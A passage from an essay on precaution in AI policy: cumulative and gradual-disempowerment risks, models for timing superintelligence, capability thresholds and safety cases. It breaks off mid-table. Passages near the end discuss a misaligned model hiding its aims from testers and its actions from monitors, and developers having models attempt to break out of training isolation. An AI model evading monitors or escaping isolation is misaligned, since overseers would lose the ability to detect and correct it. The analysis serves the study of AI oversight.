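Pain seems harder to treat in this way, because no two neighbouring settings feel different. But the self-torturer can also compare each setting with 0. If 29 feels the same as 0 and 30 does not, the thirtieth step has made a difference, even though 29 and 30 feel alike side by side. As a critic could point out, there is probably no such sharp line, and the self-torturer would give uncertain answers anywhere between about 25 and 35. But each step would then make him slightly more likely to report pain,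 which is also a difference.

If small differences count, he can use ordinary arithmetic to work out when to stop. Suppose he would pay $20 million to be free of the pain at the top setting, and the cost of the pain rises with the square of the setting.

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
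| 750 | $7.5 million | $11.25 million | −$3.75 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

He does best at setting 250. Beyond that, each step adds pain that outweighs $10,000, though he can't feel the increase. He can find this out only by comparing settings that are far apart. If someone offered him 250 steps at a time, he would accept once and then refuse. A regulator can use the same method by asking what another twenty years of a practice would do, rather than another year.

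This reply supports putting a price on the harm as much as it supports a ceiling. A tax equal to the harm of one more step would make the self-torturer stop at 250 without a plan, and a carbon tax could do the same for drivers. But someone has to put a value on the harm to set the tax, and the self-torturer may deny that a difference he can't feel harms him at all.

### Choosing a stopping point in advance

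Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. But if he plans to stop at setting 250, he will still prefer 251 when he gets there, and he can choose it. Under the usual theory of rational choice, people shouldn't pass up an option they prefer, all things considered, so he should break his plan and move to 251, then move up again the following week.

Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that taking another step may always satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he always ought to take it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers an approach based on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. This approach seems the most useful for policy. When the self-torturer chose to stop at 250, he already knew that 251 would look attractive when he got there. Reaching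 250 therefore gives him no new reason to reconsider, unless the pain or the payment differs from what he expected.

A ceiling fixed beforehand therefore lets people object to a step that does no noticeable harm, which no review of single steps can do. If the ceiling is 250, other people can see that the step to 251 breaks the rule. The ceiling also lets people choose while comparing whole outcomes. The lobster fishers of Monhegan, for example, agree on a closed season before they are out on the water looking at one more full trap.

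The main weakness of a numerical limit is that it could usually have been set slightly higher or lower. According to the University of Reading article, the reasons for setting a limit at roughly some level are often too vague to rule out a small increase, while the reason for each increase is clear. If 250 is acceptable, it is hard to believe that 251 would be a disaster, and someone who accepts 251 on those grounds can use the same argument for 252.

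The 1.5°C limit on warming is an example of this problem. Emissions at current levels add only about 0.02°C a year, so no single year's delay looked decisive. According to the Mail & Guardian, the United Nations now considers a larger breach unavoidable. On the most favourable path, warming would peak at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C, but this requires emissions to fall by 18% by 2030. Existing pledges would cut them by 5% to 8%. Countries also had other motives for delay, including self-interest, so the self-torturer explains only part of it.

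People can make a ceiling harder to move by requiring long notice for any change, allowing changes only in large steps so that the harm is visible, or giving the decision to someone who doesn't profit from an increase. They can also agree to reconsider the ceiling only when there is new evidence about the harm.

### Small harms from AI that add up

Stories about how AI might destroy humanity's future usually involve one disastrous event, such as a system that escapes control and seizes power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this *decisive* risk and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms, which people usually regard as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical level. Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

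*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe. For example, a country might survive a cyberattack on its power grid while people believe official instructions and hospitals have staff to spare, but the same attack could be far worse after it has lost both.

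Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event, the point at which humanity failed. This is partly a dispute about words, because a lake that dies of slow pollution also has a last day on which someone could have saved it. But the people living beside it don't know which day that is, and they will miss it if they watch only for a large, sudden spill.

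The stock equation suggests that the number of harms matters less than how quickly society repairs them. Suppose AI causes one disruption of size 1 every year. If society repairs 10% of the accumulated damage each year, the total never exceeds 10, but if it repairs only 1%, the total rises towards 100. Some repair may be quick, as when banks change their procedures after criminals use faked voices, but trust in courts or elections may take a generation to return. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is plausible for harms that are slow to repair, but without estimates of repair rates, nobody can say how close any society is to a critical level.

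### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a more specific mechanism. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improves only step by step and no system ever turns against them. One can set out the argument in five premises:

1. These institutions serve people partly because people control them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work.
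2. AI will become able to do most of that work, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less well.
4. Losses of influence in one area will cause losses in others.
5. The result could be a permanent loss of control over humanity's future, which would count as an existential catastrophe.

The more controversial part of the first premise is the claim about work. A government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them reasonably content, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. But pensioners do little paid work and still have a lot of political power in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners are protected because they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that this protection would also disappear if nobody's work were needed.

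*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalls after AI has replaced translators but not nurses or electricians, most people keep their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues hold that the loss could happen without any single transformative advance, but the argument still requires progress to continue for long enough.

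Competition makes the second premise more plausible. A company that keeps its human accountants while its rivals save money may go out of business, so its managers could regret the overall trend and still join it. They face the self-torturer's problem, because each replacement hardly changes humanity's influence, and also that of Barrett and Dannenberg's players, because a company that holds back bears the loss alone. But unlike the self-torturer's steps, each replacement noticeably affects the accountant who loses the job.

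Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence for the third premise. Political scientists have argued that governments are less accountable to their citizens when they don't rely on them for taxes. Norway is a well-known exception, and it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive after a government stops needing its citizens' money, at least while it still needs their work.

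People could also keep some influence as owners. If a pension fund owned shares in AI companies, its members would have an income that didn't depend on anyone hiring them. This would protect them only as long as the law protected their property and ownership was widespread. Losing influence is different from losing an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a pathway that ends with people who have no paid work and can't afford to survive, but a rich society might give everyone a comfortable life and no say in how it is run. Whether people in that society would have "enough" depends on whether the sufficiency floor includes political freedom.

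The fourth premise could work in the opposite direction, with losses in one area leading to repairs in another. Companies that grow rich from AI may buy political influence and use it to weaken labour laws, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But millions of unemployed people can also vote for higher taxes on those companies.

The last premise is the hardest to assess, because it depends on whether people could regain their influence once they had lost it.

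### What would the stock be?

For CFCs, the stock is so many tonnes of gas. Disempowerment has no agreed unit, but several things might accumulate or run down.

| Possible stock | How to measure it | How it might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that people have lost | Test how many can do the work without AI | Training, over decades |
| Decisions that no person checks | Audit companies and government agencies | New rules, if anyone is still competent to check |
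| Share of national income that doesn't come from human work | National accounts | Taxes or wider ownership |
| Lost political influence | No agreed measure | Unclear |

Skills are the closest to an ordinary stock. A country might have 1,000 radiologists with 40-year careers, with 25 retiring and 25 starting each year. If hospitals rely on AI and stop hiring new radiologists, 500 are left after 20 years. If the hospitals then go back to hiring 25 a year, the number stays at 500 for another 20 years, because 25 of the older ones still retire each year. It returns to 1,000 40 years after hiring resumes, even if new radiologists are ready to start at once. The country could shorten this by training more people, provided it still had enough teachers.

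The loss may be harmless if the AI reads scans better than people do. A count of radiologists measures how much a country depends on AI, and that dependence is bad only if the system fails or someone misuses it. Every measure in the table has the same problem. A decision that no person checks may be an improvement, whereas an extra tonne of CFCs harms the ozone layer.

Recovery also differs, because sunlight breaks down CFCs however well people govern, while people have to take back lost influence themselves and need some influence to do so. A model can represent this by making the fraction of the stock recovered each year fall as the stock grows. If *S* is the percentage of influence people have lost, the model can have them recover 0.01 × *S* × (1 − *S*/100) a year, so that recovery stops at 100. The table compares this with a constant decay of 1%, assuming no further loss in either case.

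| Stock when the losses stop | Years to fall to 60 with constant decay | Years to fall to 60 with weakening recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 11 | 30 |
| 80 | 29 | 98 |
| 95 | 46 | 254 |

In the second model, recovery is never faster than 0.25 a year. If people lose slightly more than that each year, the stock can keep rising until it reaches 100. If a constant share of the stock decayed each year instead, the same losses would level off at little more than 25. These numbers are invented, but they show that the claim of permanence holds only if people's ability to recover weakens as their losses grow.

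Recovery could also become stronger as the losses grew, at least at first. People who lose their jobs or their say in public life notice quickly and have a reason to organise, whereas CFCs have no smell and did their damage far overhead. But a strike by people whose work nobody needs puts little pressure on anyone. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends heavily on whether people react while they still have something to withhold.

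## Does the case for precaution hold for advanced AI?

People can regain lost influence only while they can still undo the steps that caused the loss, and some decisions about AI are much easier to undo than others. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A company can delete weights it has kept private, but once it has published them, it can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

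| Decision | How people can undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Delete the weights | Knowledge of how to train it, and any stolen copies |
| Using it inside the company | Stop using it | Whatever it did on the company's network, including faults in code it wrote |
| Offering it through an online service | Withdraw it, change it or block a customer | Whatever customers have already done with it |
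| Publishing the weights | No reliable way | Every copy, including those with the safeguards removed |
| Letting institutions depend on it | Return to older methods, at a growing cost | Lost skills, and years of work built around the model |

The order is only rough. Publishing weights is final, like releasing the beetle, whereas a hospital that depends on AI can in principle train radiologists again, though it may find this too expensive. If the company's security is poor, the early steps are also harder to undo than they look, because a thief could copy the weights and publish them. Withdrawing a product also doesn't undo the harm it has done, for example if a customer has already used an online service to design a virus.

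A company that already offers its model online has a good reason to wait before publishing the weights. It can watch how customers misuse the model and still publish later, so waiting has quasi-option value. In the meantime, outside researchers can't examine the weights, and users depend on one company. But users still get most of the model's benefits, so this delay is easier to justify as a precaution than a halt to training.

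Dependence is harder to control because nobody decides on it at a single moment. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that many applications run on the same general-purpose models, so a small defect in one model can affect all of them. They also argue that the case for intervening can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. For example, closing borders works best early in a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease.

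The economist Joshua Gans (2024) wants society to make AI adoption more reversible, and in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* he recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause. A bank could make its adoption more reversible by, for example, keeping enough loan officers to work for a month without its AI. The extra staff would cost money every year and rarely bring any return, so few banks would keep them unless regulators required it.

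### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when nobody can estimate how likely the outcomes are, the threat is credible, the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. In discussions of advanced AI, the worst outcome is usually human extinction.

Nobody has a reliable probability that advanced AI will cause a disaster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works through initial risks from 1% to 99%, though he calls some of these values perhaps unrealistically extreme. He also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. In a 2022 survey, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at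 least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

More research may narrow this range, but forecasting is hard because, as Kolt and colleagues explain, particular abilities can appear suddenly even though average error falls fairly predictably as developers train larger models on more data. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems in a test called FrontierMath to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 soon solved more than 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%. The condition about likelihoods therefore seems to hold for extinction, but not for an AI tool that reads X-rays, because doctors can measure how often the tool is wrong.

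Whether the threat is credible depends on how much evidence one demands. It seems credible by Resnik's fairly low standard, which an analogy or a precedent would meet. Kolt and colleagues report that models that misbehave in one setting, for instance by writing insecure code, tend to misbehave in unrelated ones, for instance by giving malicious advice. This is far less serious than extinction, but it is a precedent because it shows that developers can produce bad behaviour they did not intend.

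Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but the case for maximin also requires that the minimum it guarantees be acceptable, and Bostrom doubts that it is. About 170,000 people die every day, and he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. However, most people think extinction is worse than ordinary mortality, in which a woman who dies at 85 can hope that her grandchildren will outlive her.

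It is also unclear who can guarantee this minimum. If one company stops and its rivals continue, extinction is still possible. The worst outcome is the same either way, so maximin gives the company no reason to stop. Gardiner's principle therefore fits a joint decision by all the leading developers, or by the governments that can restrain them, much better than a decision by a single company.

The condition about gains is the most contested. Someone with a comfortable income might reasonably refuse to take a 5% risk of death for ten times as much money. But a patient with a fatal disease cares a lot about a cure, and for him the guaranteed minimum is itself a disaster. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose, and the old and sick may not live to see a later one.

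A defender of sufficiency could reply that people need only so many years of life. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, dying before about seventy is unfortunate, but living much longer does not make anyone significantly better off. It implies that people should wait significantly longer before launching superintelligence, because the benefit is smaller and the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this stance because long life seems unattractive mainly when people are ill or lonely, and superintelligence might change those conditions. Old people value their time even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to be in excellent health.

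This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the extra years are worthless. It is a weaker answer to the shift thesis, on which the extra years would still count, but for different reasons from those before seventy. Gardiner's condition about gains therefore seems to hold for most of the wealth AI might bring to people who already have enough, but not for many of the medical benefits. If less advanced or more specialised AI could provide the medicine, people could refuse the more dangerous systems and lose much less. Bostrom accepts that this is possible and might justify a considerably longer wait.

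### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They start from the premise that AI may cause human extinction, though scientists disagree about how likely this is. They then argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it binds states even without a treaty on AI, and that it now covers threats to humanity's existence as well as to the environment. They add that the right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people from such threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI before the science is settled.

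Druzin and colleagues think existing rules leave a gap. The governor of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in September 2024, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, which had not dealt with extinction. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to switch off certain systems, but Druzin and colleagues doubt how well this would work. Kolt and colleagues add that the Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. Before 1974, that definition would have left out the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer.

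The second step is the most doubtful, because the best-known text of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, covers only environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. A government could accept the principle for fisheries but deny having agreed to apply it to AI.

They also rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". That standard is too weak, because almost every serious decision carries some tiny chance of disaster. Their argument would be stronger if it required a credible threat, which AI arguably poses.

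Even if the duty exists, it leaves most of the decision open. A state could claim to meet it by funding safety research, licensing large models or banning them. The right to life may also support both sides, because a government that delays a cure has some responsibility for the people who die waiting for it. The legal argument is most useful against a government that cites scientific uncertainty as its reason for doing nothing.

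### The case for going ahead

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and Adam Thierer, who argue for permissionless innovation, would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, partly because people never see the benefits that a rule prevents. Gans cites a study which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Patents are only a rough measure of benefit, and some of the missing implants might have been dangerous, but the example shows that even the prospect of a stricter rule can discourage inventors.

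*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI should be judged by the same framework people use for housing, medicine or war, even if it could cause extinction. This objection has some force against rules that treat any chance of extinction as infinitely bad. But ordinary policy analysis also gives more weight to larger and more permanent losses, so someone who uses it can still be very cautious about AI.

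A further argument is that a pause may not reduce the danger. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military. If computer chips keep improving during the pause, developers may be able to make a sudden, more dangerous jump when it ends. A temporary pause may also become a permanent ban.

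Bostrom gives no probabilities for these possibilities, so a critic of regulation who dismisses extinction as speculative should be careful about relying on them. They are still good reasons to look closely at how a pause would work. They apply much less to a decision not to publish a model's weights, which a company can make on its own and reverse the next day.

Thierer advises letting people experiment and dealing with problems later. This advice suits an online service better than published model weights, because the owner can change the service but nobody can recall the weights.

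### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Economists have tried to quantify the gains. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), society decides how long to use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Jones says he made up the risk figures. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person.

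Using the AI for one more year therefore brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12%, and society should never use the AI. A small disagreement about a probability that nobody knows can reverse the decision.

If using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When *γ* is 1, the value of life rises slowly, so people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

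This is because well-being has an upper limit when *γ* is above 1. On Jones's scale, if *γ* is 2, an average American's well-being is 6 and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7. This limit is a mathematical version of Gardiner's condition about gains. The formula can't be right for everyone, though, because it implies that anyone living on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead. Jones does expect poor people to be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

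In the work of Gollier and colleagues, a larger *γ* weakened the case for extra prevention while people waited for better information. Jones's model includes no learning, and a larger *γ* instead makes the benefits of AI smaller relative to the lives at stake.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, with and without a rise in life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

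| *γ* | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even if AI made people infinitely rich overnight, the limit would be only 7.1% when *γ* is 2 if they didn't also live longer. Longer lives matter far more because, in this model, extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones's answers therefore depend mostly on *γ* if AI brings only wealth, and mostly on medicine if it also extends lives.

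Jones leaves out safety research and notes that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk is lower. Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), allowed for pauses. The following year, Houlden reported that he had found an error in his code and that the corrected version gave pauses longer than zero in some cases.

### Slower adoption when damage is hard to undo

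Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that could be misused or cause other damage across many sectors of the economy, and whose risks society learns about over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually start slowly before speeding up. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Jones summarises their work as showing that delay can be best when the costs are somewhat irreversible.

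A small example shows how faster growth can justify waiting. Suppose an old technology produces 100 units a year and a new one produces 110. The new one has a 4% chance of being harmful. If it is, it does no damage in the first year, but each unit it produces after that does 2 units of damage. After a year everyone will know whether it is harmful, but companies that have adopted it can't switch back. For simplicity, the example includes only one period after the first year.

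A company that adopts the new technology now gains 10 in the first year. If the technology is harmful, the company then produces 110 and does 220 of damage, for a net result of −110 instead of the old technology's 100. That loss of 210 has a 4% chance, so the average loss is 8.4. This is less than the gain of 10, so adopting now is slightly better. If the new technology's output grows by half to 165 by the second period, the possible loss rises to 265 and the average loss to 10.6, so waiting is better. Growth also makes a safe technology more valuable, but a company that waits can still adopt it after the first year.

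If half the companies could switch back at no cost, the average loss would fall to 5.3 and adopting now would again be better. This supports Gans's advice to make adoption more reversible.

As with the beetle, waiting helps only if people can learn about the harm without using the technology. Companies tend to adopt it too fast because they don't pay for all the damage they do to others. Acemoglu and Lensman find that one rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. That seems right, since a faulty model could do much more damage in a power grid than in a video game.

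### Does safety improve during the delay?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once gives people more expected years whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

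This result depends heavily on how many extra years people would gain. If they gained only 20, the limit would be 33%. It also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people discounted future years by 3% a year, as in one of Bostrom's later models, the limit for a choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 44%.

People can also wait for safer methods. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch, or 1 in 40, and *m*₁ after a successful one, or 1 in 1,400. The best delay is

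*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is the same as launching once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), the point at which another year of safety work would save no more expected years of life than ordinary deaths would cost.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Highest risk at which to launch | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
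|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Under the model, delays should be longest when the initial risk is high and safety work reduces it fairly slowly. A brief wait is enough if safety work achieves a lot, but if it achieves little, people die during the delay with almost no reduction in risk. Even with a 10% yearly improvement in safety, people should launch while the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%. Many readers will take this result as a reason to reject the model.

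Bostrom then supposes that safety work speeds up once developers have a system they could launch, because they can study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends when safety progress slows down, so these results largely reflect the phase lengths he assumed. He advises moving quickly towards such a system and then being ready to slow down before using it widely, but this advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has yet shown will happen.

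Bostrom also adds safety tests, so the launch decision can depend on their results instead of a fixed date. In the scenario above, where seven initial risks from 1% to 99% are equally likely, tests lengthen the average delay from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, they shorten the delay and slightly raise the risk. He stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

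### Do future generations count?

Bostrom says that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. The delays they produce are so short because they count only people alive today. By the same reasoning, a medieval king could have risked all of humanity for a good enough chance at an elixir of life, and the interests of everyone now alive would not have counted.

Take the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Suppose extinction would also destroy future lives worth *k* times as much as 1,400 years of life for each person now alive, and that a delay would not reduce the value of those future lives.

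| Value of future lives (*k*) | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 19% |
| 1 | 7 years | 9.5% |
| 10 | 28 years | 1.1% |
| 100 | 56 years | 0.06% |

The longer delays assume that safety keeps improving at the same rate for decades, which is doubtful. But the results clearly favor delay, and Bostrom agrees. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction.

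In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he has less time to wait than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Jones notes that his own model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the extinction risk is worse, because nobody would be left to recover.

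In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution. If AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, and *γ* is 2, discounting the future less lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

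That last result assumes that people must take the gamble now or never get the longer lives. If they can wait and take a smaller risk later, most future generations get the same medicine either way, and are worse off only if the launch goes wrong. Waiting harms people alive now, about half of whom would die during a 28-year delay under Bostrom's constant death rate.

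## Precaution when capabilities change within months

In Bostrom's model, the best delay can range from a few months to several decades. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. A company that finishes a stronger model every few months has no time to debate acceptable risk for each one, so the leading developers have written rules in advance.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares several of these rules. It finds that companies typically plan to test their models during training, before release and after release. They also set conditions for halting development if their safeguards are inadequate.

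### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in an AI system at which its developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two thresholds for computer security, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

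In terms of Steel's tripod, the harm is a severe cyberattack, the measure is a set of safeguards, and the knowledge condition is evidence about what the model can do. Nobody has to show that the model will do it. Similarly, the European Environment Agency advises treating a chemical's persistence as a warning sign before anyone knows what damage the chemical does.

A company also has to decide how sure it must be that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the controls by 25 days. OpenAI applied the second sentence of Principle 15 fairly exactly, since it did not use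 a lack of certainty as a reason for delay.

### The margin that speed demands

A threshold works only if the company notices in time that a model is approaching it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out break-ins that would take a skilled person 100 hours. If ability doubles every *D* months and the company tests every *T* months, ability can grow between two tests by a factor of

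2^(*T*/*D*).

If ability doubles every four months, a company that tests every three months must allow for growth of about 1.7 times between tests. A model that manages 60 hours at one test could pass 100 before the next, so the company has to introduce its safeguards at about 59 hours. If it tests every six months, ability could grow about 2.8 times between tests, and the safeguards have to start at 35 hours.

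| Time between tests | Ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

These margins are too small if safeguards take time to install. A company that tests every three months and needs two more months to install safeguards must allow for five months of growth, or a factor of 2.4. Its tests may also understate what a model can do. If a model that scores 40 hours can actually manage 60, the factor rises to 3.6, and the company has to start work on the safeguards when a model scores 28 hours.

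If the tests were accurate, the company will have started about five months too early. How much this matters depends on the safeguard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models it monitors. Five months of monitoring is the kind of premium Sunstein recommends accepting to keep options open. Five months without any training would be a far greater sacrifice, so it makes sense to start monitoring at a low score and halt training only at a higher one.

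OpenAI first treated a model as High in computer security in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical about seven months later. A company that tested once a year could have missed all the changes between those two ratings.

The table also shows what happens if progress speeds up. METR found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Faster development doesn't necessarily halve the doubling time of every dangerous ability, but if it did, from four months to two, a company that tests every six months would need a margin of 8 instead of 2.8. To keep the old margin, it would have to test every three months.

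No such margin helps if an ability appears suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. Developers can reduce this problem by scheduling tests by training compute as well as by date. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would test at least every time effective training compute doubled under the first version of its framework. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* rates this above Anthropic's wider intervals, citing research in which models fully acquired the ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt over a fivefold increase in compute. Tests at every doubling would fall at least twice within such a range, while tests at every quadrupling might fall only once.

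But compute is an incomplete guide too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what a model can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A model can therefore become more dangerous after training, when someone finds a better way to use it, which is a reason to repeat the tests on old models.

### Safety cases

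With a threshold, a company may normally carry on until its tests show that a model has, or may have, become dangerous. A *safety case*, a method from safety-critical industries, reverses this default. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against going ahead.

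*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both the development and the release of advanced models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

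Anthropic's August Risk Report illustrates what such a case involves. Part of its core argument concerns *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic supports its assessment with eight main claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model in all situations is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way.

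Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a model is misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop it if it were. The chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards would fail is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. The argument's structure doesn't determine whether 0.8% is acceptable. The 60% is also hard to estimate. A model that can hide its aims from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors, so safeguards that stop ordinary models 60% of the time could do much worse against this one.

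A safety case for training is also difficult because the finished model does not exist yet. Nobody can examine its behaviour, so the developer has to argue mainly that the model could do little damage however it behaved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour after release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Relying on isolation first seems right, because people can test it before they know how the new model will behave.

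### When OpenAI held back

By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before release. It is easier to judge whether such rules constrain the company from its actions than from its written policies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early case in which the company withdrew its employees' access to a model. The table adds later cases from OpenAI's other posts and from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

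| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
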